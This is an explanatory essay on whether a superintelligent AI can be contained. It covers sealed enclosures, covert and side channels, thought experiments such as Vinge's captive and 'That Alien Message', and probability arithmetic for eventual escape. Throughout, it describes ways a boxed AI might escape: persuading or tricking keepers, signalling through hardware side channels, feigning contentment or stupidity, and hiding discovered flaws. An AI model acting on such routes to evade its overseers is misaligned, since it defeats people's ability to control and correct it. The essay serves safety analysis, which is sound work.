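# Can a Superintelligence Be Contained? Sealed Enclosures and the Snow Globe Analogy

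## What does it mean to seal a superintelligence in an enclosure?

Containment, which many writers call "boxing", means running an AI system behind barriers so that it can affect the outside world only in ways its operators allow. A reference entry on the forum LessWrong describes it as isolating a powerful AI from the world, apart from limited communication with a human liaison. The literature is mainly about systems more capable than people. One view is that any enclosure will fail if the system inside has enough time. The opposing view is that a small group with fairly ordinary software tools could build a good enough enclosure before any such system exists.

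The philosopher Nick Bostrom put the first claim most plainly in a 2015 talk, *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?*: "Sooner or later, it will out." He argues that even if the system runs in secure software, a superintelligence would probably find bugs in it, since human hackers do so all the time. Unplugging the network cable may not be enough either, because human hackers get past that by talking employees into handing over access. People who picture the system as a mind shut in a snow globe, with all the time it wants, are making much the same claim. These are reasons to doubt that the enclosure will hold forever, but Bostrom goes further and predicts that it will fail. Whether endless time justifies that prediction is a question of probability, which Bostrom does not work out in the talk.

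Fewer people defend the second claim outright, though its timing is generally agreed. According to a summary of Bostrom's views published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, any controls would have to be in place before superintelligence arrives, because it may be impossible to impose them afterwards. The dispute is over whether anything built beforehand would be strong enough. Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) take a middle position in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*. Every major sandboxing product they looked at had critical flaws discovered within the previous two years, and they saw no reason to think any of these products would withstand a smarter-than-human intelligence. They still expected computer security to reduce the risk of escape substantially, and they wanted a design that experts could eventually trust.

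### Terms

A superintelligence is a system "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", according to Bostrom's 1997 definition, which TerminalAwareness, Trenor and Sotala quote in an Alignment Forum entry. It would outperform people in law, chemistry and salesmanship by as wide a margin as the best chess programs outperform grandmasters. Skill in one field is not enough. Babcock and colleagues remark that the chess computer Deep Blue was no match for a person even at tic-tac-toe.

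Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a system that matches people across most mental tasks. It has the range of a competent new colleague who can draft a letter, check the accounts and learn the office software in a week. Non-AGI tools, such as spelling checkers and programs that verify mathematical proofs, are strong only at particular jobs.

The enclosure is everything that separates the system from the world: software, hardware, building and rules for staff. Its keepers are the people who build, run and guard it. The sandbox is the software part, which limits what a running program can reach. Web browsers run each page's code in a sandbox, so opening a news site does not give the site access to the photographs on the reader's disk. An air gap is the absence of any network connection, as with a laptop that has no network cable or wireless card and takes new files only from a memory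 stick. Babcock and colleagues point out that an air gap does not stop the system from tampering with the tests that researchers run on it, the monitoring, or the hardware underneath.

A channel is any path by which the inside and outside of an enclosure can affect each other, whether or not anyone intended it. A letter slot in a front door is a channel. A side channel is an unintended channel that arises from the physical workings of a machine. For example, a neighbour who hears the washing machine through the wall learns that somebody is at home, though nobody sent a message. In *The AI containment problem*, Yampolskiy gives the example of a processor's cooling fan, which a system could use to send signals if it controlled the fan.

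A program escapes if it affects the outside world in any way its keepers did not permit, even if it never copies itself anywhere. Persuading someone to let it out also counts. By this definition, a prisoner who slips a letter past the censor or charms a guard into unlocking the door has escaped, just like one who tunnels out.

### Four grades of sealing

Enclosures differ most in the channels that the keepers open on purpose.

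| Grade | Intended channels while the system runs | What the keepers gain | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully sealed | None | Custody of the system, and nothing they can read | Side channels; the keepers' own decision to open it |
| Inward data only | Data and commands go in | A way to update, correct or redirect the system | All of the above, plus whatever the data reveal about the world and the keepers |
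| Oracle | Questions go in, answers come out | Answers | All of the above, plus the people who read and act on the answers |
| Agent with tools | The system also acts, through software, networks or machines | Finished work | All of the above, plus everything the tools can reach |

Even at the strictest grade, some channels remain. A real machine draws power and gives off heat, so "fully sealed" can only mean that nobody has deliberately provided a channel. The keepers may still cut the power, which ends the run, but they cannot observe the system without breaking the seal. Reading its logs opens an outward channel and in practice moves the enclosure to the oracle grade, even if nobody has asked a question. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group summary of Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, notes that the system must interact with the world to be useful and that small interactions are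 hard to eliminate. Full sealing is therefore the easiest grade to defend but the hardest to find a use for, except perhaps to store a system that its keepers distrust but would rather not delete.

Babcock and colleagues argue that sending data into the enclosure can be dangerous even if nothing comes back out. Books on psychology or negotiation, security manuals, personal details about the researchers and even novels could help a system plan an escape. The keepers have an advantage over ordinary defenders of computer systems because they control everything the system learns from. They lose part of this advantage if they also teach the system what people value, because the same information is useful for manipulating people.

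*Thinking inside the box* (2012), by Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, defines an "oracle" as an AI that does not act in the world except by answering questions. Armstrong's *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* (2013) compares oracles with "genies", which try to carry out their owners' wishes, and "sovereigns", which act on goals of their own. Armstrong rated oracles as safer than general AIs but not particularly safe. At the fourth grade, the enclosure consists largely of limits on what the AI's tools may do. The containment failures of 2026 involved agents of this kind.

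The 2017 guidelines by Babcock and colleagues use a different scale, which sorts containment measures by strength and by cost to the researchers. Light containment is cheap and convenient, and includes firewalls and ordinary sandboxes. Medium containment keeps costs within the same order of magnitude. Heavy containment is meant to be theoretically impossible to circumvent, for example by limiting output to a small number of yes-or-no answers. Babcock and colleagues expected competition to make heavy containment impractical, since any developer who adopted it would fall behind. The two scales are independent, so an oracle could run in a light sandbox.

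### Why contain a system at all?

An enclosure is useful mainly because its keepers can't be sure that the system's goals are good. Bostrom treats intelligence as skill in steering the world towards a goal, and argues that this skill doesn't guarantee a goal people would find worthwhile. A system told to make people smile might do amusing things while it is weak, but wire up their facial muscles once it is powerful enough. Babcock and colleagues add the thesis of "basic AI drives", which holds that a system with almost any goal will tend to develop subgoals such as preserving itself and acquiring resources, because these help with nearly everything else. Such a system would have a reason to behave well under examination, whatever it planned to do later.

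The obvious remedy is to test the system before releasing it. *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016), an earlier paper by the same three researchers, points out that the tests may themselves be unsafe once a system is as intelligent as a person. An enclosure lets the testing go ahead. This reasoning applies even if no one believes the system is hostile, because its developers may have made a mistake, and experience with software suggests that they will.

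Work on the goals themselves is called alignment. Bostrom's book divides the field into "capability control", which limits what a system can do, and "motivation selection", which shapes what it aims at. *Superintelligence 13* lists boxing as a form of capability control, along with incentives for cooperation, deliberate stunting of the system's abilities, and tripwires that shut it down if it crosses some boundary. *Superintelligence 20*, from the same reading group, reports Bostrom's view that capability control is a short-term measure and that people will eventually have to choose the system's motivations. Babcock and colleagues agree, and describe containment as a tool for developing systems that would not need it.

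Boxing on its own mostly buys time, according to *Superintelligence 13*. The enclosure might fail, and even if it holds, a contained superintelligence does nothing about an uncontained one that someone less careful builds next year. The summary adds that this view may be too gloomy, since a controlled system might be nearly as useful as a trustworthy one, or might at least help people reach a more stable situation.

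Some reviewers of the book thought the problem was overstated. *Superintelligence 13* quotes Brian Clegg, who wanted more attention to simple ways of pulling the plug, if necessary at the power station. *Superintelligence 20* quotes Ernest Davis at length. He argued that good goals are easier to instil than Bostrom supposed, because a system able to manipulate people must understand their morality, and he found it hard to see what would then prevent engineers from getting the system to follow it. His argument depends on that last step, which looks weak because confidence tricksters understand honesty very well and still deceive people. If Davis is right, however, enclosures matter much less than their advocates think.

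### The confinement problem

Computer scientists worked on containment long before anyone applied it to superintelligence. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how a customer could run somebody else's program on private data and be sure it would not pass the data to the program's owner. A firm that runs its payroll through an outside supplier's software has this problem. Lampson wanted a solution that would hold for any program, including one written to leak data.

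Some of the leaks on Lampson's list are obvious. The program could remember the data until its owner next used it, or write them to a file that the owner can open. A less obvious leak is the bill that the owner has to receive, since its figures can carry a few bits of information. A program can also vary its load on the machine in a pattern that another program running at the same time can detect from changes in performance. That signal is noisy, but as long as the effect is not zero, codes from information theory can get a message through reliably, though more slowly.

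Lampson drew three categories from these cases. Storage channels run through files and other memory that an outside program can later read. Legitimate channels are the program's proper outputs, such as the bill. Covert channels are mechanisms that nobody intended for communication. In the university lecture *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*, Shmatikov adds the timing channel, which carries a message in the timing of events. Side channels, in the sense used here, are covert channels that come from the machine's physical workings.

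Lampson first required that a confined program keep no memory from one use to the next. With that requirement met, it is enough that the program never call any other program. Lampson called this rule total isolation but judged it impractical, because ordinary programs constantly depend on the supervisor, the part of the operating system that allocates time and storage. His alternative allows calls to other programs, but only if they are trusted or also confined. The customer must also determine everything that enters the legitimate and covert channels, and the supervisor must enforce this, slowing the program down if necessary.

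Lampson argued that a trustworthy supervisor could be written, since the number of channels is "surprisingly large, but certainly not infinite", and people can find and block them one at a time. He also conceded that no rigorous way of identifying every channel is likely to exist for a system of even moderate complexity. In the present dispute, builders can point to the finite list of channels, while sceptics can ask how anyone would know that the list was complete.

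In a 1975 reply to Lampson, Steven Lipner concluded that designers could close storage and legitimate channels with little loss of efficiency, but that closing covert channels seemed to carry an unreasonable performance penalty, according to lecture slides from Purdue University. Lampson had already suggested a less demanding option for customers who can tolerate some leakage: limiting the rate at which a covert channel can carry information.

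Yampolskiy (2011), in *Leakproofing the singularity*, restated the problem for AI and proposed a protocol that might delay the harm from a superintelligence while people benefited from it. A sealed superintelligence would be easier to confine than Lampson's leaky program in one respect, because it would start without an accomplice outside who knows the code and is waiting for the message. A faint pattern in its power use would do nothing until something outside picked it up and responded. However, the rule about memory is hard to keep for a mind that runs for years. Babcock and colleagues suggest a partial version, in which the system carries over no information about its researchers between runs. A superintelligence might also persuade its keepers to release it, a risk Lampson did not have to consider.

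### Three separate questions

Arguments about containment tend to merge three separate questions. The LessWrong entry distinguishes two of them, whether people can prevent the system from interacting with the world and whether they can prevent it from convincing them to let it out. The first can be divided further into whether the system could ever get out and whether it would do so within a given period. These questions can have different answers. On the same street, a locksmith may be able to open almost any front door, while most houses go unburgled in a given year and some owners leave the key under the mat.

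1. Is escape possible in principle?
2. How likely is escape within a given period?
3. Would people keep the enclosure shut?

One working flaw is enough to answer yes to the first question. Answering no is much harder, because it requires an argument that covers every channel, and Lampson doubted that anyone could list them all rigorously.

The second question concerns the hazard, which is the chance of escape in a given period if none has happened before it. Keepers who need an enclosure for two years of testing can accept a yearly hazard that would be far too high over ten thousand years. Yampolskiy thinks long-term confinement is unlikely to succeed, and Babcock and colleagues cite with approval the writer Vernor Vinge's view that it is impractical in the long run. They all still recommend building enclosures, which is consistent if the enclosures have only a limited job to do.

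The third is about the keepers. Bostrom's talk includes the software bug and the gullible employee as steps in one argument, but fixing the bug leaves the employee just as gullible. Babcock and colleagues see some hope because very few people need direct contact with the system, and a laboratory can screen and train them carefully. But those few might face extremely clever trickery. A member of staff might also release the system out of conviction, and a working prototype would attract spies. Keepers might even unseal the system without being tricked, because a rival is catching up or the running costs have become hard to justify. The system would then be out, but it would not have escaped by the definition above, because the keepers permitted what followed.

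## What does the snow globe analogy say, and where does it fit?

In the snow globe analogy, a superintelligent mind lives in a small world behind glass, with no door. It thinks better than anyone outside and can study the glass for as long as it likes. People draw opposite conclusions from this picture.

One conclusion is that a clever prisoner who never has to stop looking will find a flaw in the glass, because everything people make has flaws. A recent version of this argument appears in *The Zookeeper*, a newsletter essay about one of the sandbox failures of 2026. The essay focuses less on how that sandbox failed than on whether any containment strategy can work indefinitely.

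The other conclusion depends on the prisoner having no tools. Understanding the glass does not weaken it, so even a prisoner who knew exactly where it was thinnest would still need something to hit it with.

Both conclusions depend on facts that the analogy leaves out. Patience helps only if there is a flaw within the prisoner's reach. A chess player with a king and one bishop against a bare king can think forever without finding a checkmate, because none exists. The prisoner's apparent lack of tools protects the keepers only if the prisoner really has none and nobody outside will help. A prisoner with a telephone, for example, may be able to get that help. These conditions vary from one enclosure to another, so we can't tell from the analogy whether they hold.

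### Older thought experiments

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge described a similar captive in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He was answering Eric Drexler, a writer on nanotechnology, who had argued that people could confine superhuman machines and safely examine and use their results. Vinge called confinement "intrinsically impractical". He compared the machine to a person who cannot leave their house and has only limited data access to their masters, who think a million times more slowly. Over years of the captive's own time, he argued, the captive could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set them free.

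This captive escapes without breaking a wall. Its masters let it out by following its advice, which reaches them through a channel they opened on purpose. The captive is an oracle, so the example doesn't directly apply to a fully sealed enclosure.

The captive's speed also helps less than it seems. At a million to one, one minute for the masters lasts nearly two years for the captive, and one day lasts more than 2,700. Ten years of planning would take about five minutes outside, hardly enough time for the masters to read the advice, let alone act on it. A period of years by the captive's clock therefore looks much too short. The captive could wait longer, but Vinge expected such a mind to "burn out" within a few weeks of outside time. It would still have tens of thousands of years by its own clock, but it would spend most of them waiting for replies.

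Vinge called this kind of fast thinking "weak superhumanity" and thought strong superhumanity would be profoundly different. He doubted that a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would reach any human insight in a thousand years. By the same reasoning, a patient prisoner might never find a way out, since some discoveries may be beyond a given mind however long it works. This is less reassuring about a superintelligence, which by definition has more than speed.

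Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, put humanity in the captive's position in his 2008 story *That Alien Message*. *Hacking the Simulation* (Yampolskiy, 2022) quotes the story as an example of a long-term escape plan. The stars begin to flicker in a pattern, and over thousands of years unusually intelligent humans work out that slow, rather dim aliens are running their universe on a computer. The humans also pretend to be stupid. They learn the aliens' psychology, persuade them to grant access to the alien equivalent of the Internet, and find an unsuspecting alien to do some laboratory work for them. Between the first conversation and the end, three days pass for the aliens and half a billion years for humanity. At that ratio, about sixty billion to one, the captives have far more time to wait than at Vinge's million to one.

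Unlike the captive in Vinge's house, the human captives in this story start with almost no knowledge of the outside and have to infer it, and they hide how much they have understood. They are surprisingly cautious about their enclosure, although the story is often told as a warning about what sheer intelligence can do. They decide not to look for bugs in the simulation, in case they shut themselves down by accident, and they wait a million years for the aliens to explain how to signal back. Everything they achieve afterwards depends on that return channel, the only way out the story gives them.

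Scott Alexander's chimp analogy, from his Astral Codex Ten post *Testing AI's GeoGuessr Genius* (2025), is about imagination more than time. A chimp in a tree might feel safe from humans because it could never predict arrows, ladders, chainsaws or helicopters. In the same way, keepers might block every escape route they could think of, and the system might escape through one they couldn't. Alexander attributes this argument to "speculators" and also gives a reply from more sober people, who suggest that the step from chimp to human may have been a one-time gain. Humans cannot build starships but can tell stories about them, so a starship built by something cleverer would not be incomprehensible to them. There may be nothing left that would surprise people as much as a helicopter surprises a chimp.

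Alexander looked for evidence by giving o3, an OpenAI model of the time, some of his own photographs and asking it to guess where he took them. It placed a picture of some rocks and an imaginary country's flag close to the right hamlet in Nepal, and for the first time he felt like the chimp staring at the helicopter. It also wrongly placed a Michigan lawn in the Pacific Northwest. He was slightly reassured because the model seemed to use clues a person could follow, such as vegetation, rock and the colour of the sky. After readers ran their own tests, he reported in *Highlights From The Comments On AI Geoguessr* that the model did best at tourist spots and that a human GeoGuessr champion could do comparable things.

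One game played by a model from 2025 is weak evidence about superintelligence. Still, the man who took the Nepal photograph didn't realise how much it revealed, and keepers could make the same mistake about anything they pass into an enclosure.

The chimp example is also open to doubt. A forum post, *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, objects that human dominance over chimps is a sample of one and proposes looking at other pairs of species, such as chimps and leopards. Leopards sometimes kill chimps, though chimps are presumably smarter. A more serious problem for the containment question is that the humans pursuing the chimp are free. They have ladders and helicopters because a whole society has mined the metal and built the factories. To fit containment, the example would need chimps holding a human in a pit. The human might know exactly how a helicopter works and still never get out.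 Befriending the chimp that brings the food would probably give the human a better chance of escape.

### The simulation argument

According to the simulation hypothesis, somebody outside the universe is running it as a computer simulation. If so, people are already in something like a snow globe, and Yampolskiy proposes using what is known about containing AI to judge whether they could get out.

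1. Research on containment suggests that nobody can contain a superintelligence in the long run.
2. A simulated universe is an enclosure too. For an AI inside it, the simulation is just one more layer around the box that people have built.
3. A superintelligence should therefore be able to break out of the simulation, and it could help people to do the same.

He then draws the contrapositive, that if nobody can escape from the simulation, even with a superintelligence's help, then it must be possible to contain an AI, at least in theory. The two claims are logically equivalent, so both depend on whether the link between AI boxes and universes is sound.

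That link looks weak. "Nobody can contain a superintelligence" rules out containment in a simulated universe only if it means that no possible enclosure would hold, whoever built it. The literature on containment is about human keepers, so at best it supports the claim that no enclosure built by people would hold. That narrower claim does not apply to an enclosure whose builders may be far more capable than anything inside. Yampolskiy concedes that a higher intelligence may be able to box a lower one, but not the other way round. Wood (2023), in *Bursting out of Confinement*, uses this gap in intelligence to explain why most people expect an AI to escape from humans but do not expect humans to escape from their simulators. He adds that a superintelligence could help people close the gap.

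A reader raised a different objection in a forum discussion of the paper *How to Escape From the Simulation*. People expect to keep AI in very permeable enclosures, because the owners want some value out of them, and the reader thought nobody had considered an enclosure with no input or feedback at all. If the universe is a simulation, it appears to run without outside interference. The first step's pessimism about containment would then be based on leaky enclosures, while the conclusion is about a nearly sealed one.

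The argument also works in reverse. If a simulated universe could hold a superintelligence forever, it would be false that every enclosure eventually fails. That would be little practical help to people trying to contain an AI. The simulators might rely on resources that no human laboratory will ever have, and their enclosure holds the keepers along with the AI, so an AI that could never leave the universe could still escape its laboratory. There may also be no simulation, in which case nobody can escape from it because it doesn't exist, which has no bearing on whether an AI can be contained. Calum Chace, a writer on AI, also doubts the comparison in a piece titled *Roman Yampolskiy*, calling it "probably not a true parallel".

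Yampolskiy also makes the stronger claim that either boxing an AI or escaping from the simulation must be possible, but not both. This does not follow even if the original link is sound, because the link rules out only the case in which both are impossible. Both could be possible if careful engineers built a good enclosure inside a universe whose simulators had been careless.

### Comparing the globe with a real enclosure

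How well the snow globe fits a real enclosure depends partly on what the AI inside knows at the start. Unlike a mind that knows only the inside of its globe, a real system will probably have learned from human writing before it is sealed in, so it will understand computers and people well. It may know much less about the particular machine it runs on. Yampolskiy describes how players of the game *Super Mario World* reprogrammed it while it was running, using only the ordinary controllers, and concludes that a sufficiently intelligent Mario could have done so from within. However, the players could study the console from outside, and many of their sequences of moves fail if Mario is a single pixel out of place. Yampolskiy also reports that researchers who studied an old games machine using standard experimental methods learned very little about how it worked. Intelligence might partly make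 up for not being able to study the machine from outside, but an outsider's knowledge is a large advantage, and the AI's keepers can withhold much of it.

The captives also differ in what they can physically move. The mind in the globe has some artificial snow, while a mind in a computer has no hands but can use the side channels of its hardware. Whether the snow or the side channels can serve as tools depends on what surrounds them. In a 1988 story by the roboticist Hans Moravec, which Yampolskiy reprints, simulated creatures called Cellticks can only switch the cells of a grid on and off, but the grid appears on a programmer's screen, so they use it to write him a message. The simulated creatures in a 2008 story by Greg Egan have a much easier time because their owner builds them an apparatus for handling real atoms, which they use to leave and take their computer with them. A prisoner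 without tools is therefore a fair model of a fully sealed system but a poor one of an AI agent, whose keepers give it tools.

Whether anyone outside communicates with the prisoner matters even more. Moravec's programmer answers the Cellticks, alters the program so that they can talk, and later gives them cameras, microphones and a body on wheels. The enclosure stays intact throughout. Almost all the escapes that Yampolskiy found in the literature rely on this kind of outside help, and he judges that an unassisted escape might be possible but would be much harder. Most of these escapes are fictional and prove nothing about real machines, but it is suggestive that even novelists usually include outside help. The philosopher David Chalmers, whom Yampolskiy quotes, thinks simulated beings may be hard to contain, at least if people communicate with them. A snow globe illustrates isolation poorly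 in this respect, because its glass is transparent and a prisoner inside could watch the room and signal to anyone who looks in.

Some walls are designed, while others are laws of nature that the captive happens to live under. The maker of a snow globe designs the glass to hold water and glitter, and nobody tests it against a prisoner. Yampolskiy remarks that a simulation meant as a prison would probably have several layers of security, while one meant for entertainment would be much easier to leave. A purpose-built enclosure should likewise be more secure than a snow globe. But designers make mistakes, and although laws of nature contain none, they may have consequences that nobody has noticed yet. Real enclosures have both kinds of wall, since the keepers write the software but can't change the physics of the hardware.

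A designed wall may also be easy to recognise. The online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues, under the heading *What if we make it think it's in a simulation?*, that an AI could tell the real world from a synthetic one with great confidence, because the real world has simple laws that account for everything in it, while a synthetic one looks like a video game with an AI grafted on. An AI that recognises that its wall was designed also learns that there is an outside, and that there may be someone there to talk to.

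Finally, the analogy assumes that the prisoner wants to leave. The thesis of basic AI drives suggests that an AI would want to, and Yampolskiy counts escape among those drives because there is more knowledge and computing power outside. Wood adds that an AI instructed not to seek freedom might disregard those instructions if they conflicted with its other objectives.

These arguments apply only to a captive that has goals outside its enclosure, or at least a use for more resources, and that thinks trying to escape is worth the risk. Yampolskiy himself warns that trying to escape from a simulation could lead the simulation's owners to shut it down, and that a world designed for its inhabitants' well-being might be better than the one outside. A captive might stay for either reason. Its keepers could not easily rely on this, because a captive that was only waiting for a chance to escape would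 look just as content.

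## Does unlimited time make escape certain?

In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), Yampolskiy repeats what he calls the Fundamental Thesis of Security, that every security system will eventually fail, and adds, "If your security system has not failed, just wait longer." No observation could disprove this claim, since an enclosure that had held for a thousand years might still fail later. But the claim is partly about probability, and simple arithmetic can test that part.

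People worry about eventual escape because they may not get a second chance at containment. Ordinary security teams try to keep successful attacks rare and clean up after the ones that get through. In *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity*, Yampolskiy and Spellchecker (2016) argue that a single failure of a superintelligent system could be a catastrophe with no chance of recovery, so the only acceptable number of failures is zero, which they think is unachievable.

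### Adding up the hazards

Divide the future into years and write h₁ for the hazard in the first year, h₂ for the hazard in the second, and so on. The enclosure holds through the first year with probability 1 − h₁. To last two years it must hold in the first and then again in the second, so the two probabilities multiply. The chance that it is still holding after N years is

S(N) = (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − h_N)

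With a hazard of 10% in each of two years, for example, the enclosure survives with probability 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%.

Escape is certain in the limit if S(N) shrinks to zero as the years go on. As long as no single hazard reaches 1, this happens exactly when the hazards add up to infinity. The proof has two halves:

1. Suppose the sum is infinite. The number 1 − h is never larger than e^(−h), so S(N) is never larger than e raised to minus the sum of the first N hazards. As the sum grows without limit, S(N) goes to zero.
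2. Suppose the sum is finite. Then there is some year after which all the remaining hazards together come to less than one half. The chance of an escape in those later years is no larger than that sum, so the enclosure survives all of them with a probability above one half. It also had some chance of getting through the earlier years, because there are finitely many of them and none had a hazard of 1. Multiplying the two chances gives a number above zero.

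The table works out the chance of escape for four enclosures.

| Yearly hazard | Within 10 years | Within 100 years | Within 1,000 years | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.99% | 100% |
| 1%, then half as much each year | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 1% divided by the number of the year | 2.9% | 5.1% | 7.2% | 100% |
| Always 1 in 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.1% | just under 1% | 100% |

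The first enclosure, the one pessimists have in mind, reaches even odds of escape after 69 years. The cryptographer Martin Hellman reasoned the same way about nuclear deterrence. In *Nuclear War*, he imagines someone who plays Russian roulette once a day with a 600-chambered revolver. The player has about a 5% chance of dying in the first month and might last for years, but the extra chambers only delay death. Hellman concluded that freezing the arsenals would not be enough, and that people had to reduce each of the small risks that make up the total.

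If the hazard falls fast enough, the total risk stays small forever. The Strategist's *Is nuclear war inevitable?* (2022) quotes a calculation by Richard Garwin, who designed the first hydrogen bomb. If the chance of nuclear war is 1% this year and each year's chance is 80% of the one before, the chance that one ever happens is only 5%. The essay also reports an argument that the risk never reaches zero even if people halve it every year. That is true of the yearly risk, but the total never exceeds 2%, as the second row shows.

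The third enclosure has a hazard of 1% in the first year, half of 1% in the second, a third of 1% in the third, and so on. The sum of these hazards, a harmonic series, grows without limit but extremely slowly. Escape is therefore certain given unlimited time, but it would probably take so long that an engineer could reasonably ignore that certainty. The chance of escape is only 21% after 13.8 billion years, about the present age of the universe, and reaches 50% after roughly 10³⁰ years.

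Keepers who want a total risk below 1% over a thousand years need something like the fourth enclosure, but they would have trouble showing that they had built it. To be 95% confident from a clean record alone that the hazard is below 1 in 100,000 a year, they would need about 300,000 years of operation, or 300,000 identical enclosures running for a year. Short records can mislead people. *Catching Treacherous Turn* (Turchin, 2021), a plan for containing AI behind many barriers, mentions that the space shuttle worked on the first try and failed on its 25th flight. Confidence in a hazard this low would have to come mostly from understanding how the enclosure works.

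### When one year affects the next

All four examples fix each year's hazard in advance. This makes sense if the years are independent, like coin tosses, so that events in one year don't change the odds in another. The Strategist objects to treating nuclear war this way, arguing that war was less likely in 1963 precisely because the Cuban missile crisis had made it so likely in 1962.

A captive can learn from its attempts too. Suppose an enclosure has one flaw, which could be in any of ten places, and the captive can test one place a year. If it forgets each result and picks at random, the hazard is 10% every year, and it has a 65% chance of escaping within ten years. If it remembers which places it has tried, the hazard rises from one in ten to one in nine, then one in eight, and reaches 100% in the tenth year, so it is certain to escape by then. But an attempt that sets off an alarm lets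 the keepers repair the weak spot, which may lower the hazard.

The product formula still holds, because the hazard is by definition the chance of escape given that none has happened yet. But the keepers can't assume that the hazard they measure in the first year will apply to every later year.

Assuming a constant hazard also means assuming that there is a flaw to find. Suppose the keepers think it equally likely that their enclosure has no flaw and that it has one which the captive has a 1% chance of finding each year. The chance of escape then never exceeds 50%, however long the captive has. After a century without an escape, the keepers can lower their estimate that a flaw exists from 50% to about 27%, since a flaw would probably have led to an escape by then. This is less reassuring if the captive may have already found the flaw and be waiting for a better moment to use it.

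Keepers often add barriers to lower the hazard, but here too the benefit depends heavily on whether the barriers fail independently. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) compares one safeguard that fails with probability 0.01 with ten that each fail with probability 0.1. If the ten fail independently, the chance that all of them fail is one in ten billion. Turchin makes the same calculation for thirty much weaker measures. If each fails nine times out of ten, all thirty fail together only about 4% of the time. But he concedes that a capable enough agent might get through every stage or find a way round them all. If there is a 1% chance that one discovery defeats every barrier, the total risk stays at 1% or more even after adding a hundred more barriers of the same kind.

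### What time cannot supply

Even with infinite time, a computer with finite memory can't try infinitely many different things. A machine with n bits of memory has at most 2ⁿ possible states. If it is deterministic and nothing outside affects it, each state determines the next, so within 2ⁿ steps it must return to an earlier state and then repeat the same sequence forever. A three-bit machine, for example, must repeat a state within eight steps.

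A mind on such a machine can therefore have only finitely many different thoughts. If it has not escaped by the time it starts repeating them, it never will, so the hazard drops to zero and the sum of the hazards is finite. This refutes the claim that every captive must escape given infinite time.

This argument is useless as a safety measure, though. A machine with only 300 bits of memory has more possible states than there are atoms in the observable universe. With a million bits, enough to store one small photograph, the number of states has more than 300,000 digits. Keepers will never see a large AI go through all its possible states. The argument also fails if the machine isn't completely closed, since a single random hardware error can push it out of its loop.

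Missing information is a more practical limit, and codes show how it differs from a lack of time. Most modern codes are secure because breaking them would take too much computation. At a trillion keys a second, an attacker would need about 10¹⁹ years to try every 128-bit key. With unlimited time, the attacker would find the right key, and would usually recognise it because the decrypted message made sense.

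Unlimited time does not help an attacker break a one-time pad. The sender and receiver share a random key at least as long as the message, keep it secret and use it only once. If the message has four letters, some key turns the coded letters into "stay" and another turns them into "flee", and both keys are equally likely. An attacker who tries every key ends up with every possible four-letter message and no way to choose among them. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, proved in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* that the one-time pad keeps a message perfectly secret even from an enemy with "unlimited time and manpower".

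So at least one kind of protection does not weaken with time. Keepers can put a captive in the attacker's position by choosing a random number after sealing it in and never letting any trace of the number inside. The captive can list every possible value, but it cannot work out which is right by thinking harder. It could test guesses only if something outside responded to them, and the keepers can limit the number of tries. Such a limit is why a four-digit PIN protects a bank card quite well, although anyone could write out all ten thousand combinations in a day or two. How much the captive could work out about things that are not random is a separate question.

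The one-time pad also shows how such guarantees fail in practice. American codebreakers in the Venona project read some Soviet messages because the Soviets had reused some of their pads. Shannon's proof was sound, but it applies only if each pad is used once. An enclosure also has to protect many things besides messages, which are all a one-time pad protects.

### Thinking time and clock time

Vinge's captive thinks a million times faster than its captors, so it gets through a year of thought in about 32 seconds. A hazard of "1% a year" could therefore mean 1% per calendar year or 1% every 32 seconds.

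Some hazards come from thinking alone, such as the chance that the captive spots a bug in code it can already read. These grow with the time the captive spends thinking. If the hazard is 1% for each year of thought, a captive that thinks a million times faster than a human has an even chance of escaping within about 36 minutes. Thinking faster doesn't hasten hazards that depend on outside events, such as a guard's mistake or a failing power supply. In *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) imagined a superfast AI that needed physical work done outside, and guessed that its plan would take about a week. At a millionfold speed, that week would allow more than 19,000 years of thought, though the AI would spend much of it waiting for deliveries.

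Speed makes the captive more dangerous early in a run but may make it less dangerous later, because it will sooner discover anything it can discover by thought alone. An enclosure that has held such a mind for a month has withstood about 80,000 years of thinking, and the captive would probably have escaped by then if thought alone were enough. The keepers could still be wrong if the captive were hiding what it had found. They would also have to start worrying again whenever they gave it new information or more memory, since it would then have something new to think about.

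### Who controls the clock

In the snow globe, nobody can stop the prisoner from thinking, but the keepers of a real AI can cut its power. Turchin suggests a switch that turns the system off unless a person confirms, say, every hour that it should keep running. If the keepers fall ill, lose interest or forget, the system shuts down, whereas an ordinary off switch would leave it running.

Turchin also warns that off switches are becoming harder to rely on because large programs increasingly run in the cloud, on computers whose location their users may not know. For an enclosure, this is mainly a reason to keep the system on a machine its keepers own and can reach. A switch also works only if someone is willing to press it, so it offers little protection against a system that can persuade its keepers not to.

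Keepers who do not want to end a project can reset the system by restoring an earlier copy. In the example of the ten possible flaws, a reset after each test would erase the captive's notes and return the hazard to one in ten. If the system is deterministic and receives exactly the same input, the new run will repeat the old one, with no new chance of escape. But the keepers will still remember what the captive told them, and if they type some of it into the next run, they may restore some of the information the reset erased.

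Turchin goes furthest in this direction. He accepts that confinement "cannot work infinitely long" and proposes using a full AGI only a limited number of times. He calls each use a tick, which for an oracle means one answer. If each tick has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a fatal error, the chance of avoiding one is about 90% over 1,000 ticks and 37% over 10,000. A self-driving car makes decisions constantly, and Turchin reckons it must make no more than one fatal mistake in about three billion of them. An oracle asked only a thousand important questions would not need to be nearly as reliable on each one.

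He wants to save ticks by passing as much work as possible to narrower software. Instead of asking an AGI to find drugs that extend life, for example, the keepers could ask it once for a program that searches for them, then run that program as often as they liked. They would run the AGI less often, but the program leaves the enclosure. If they have missed something harmful in it, they may run it thousands of times outside.

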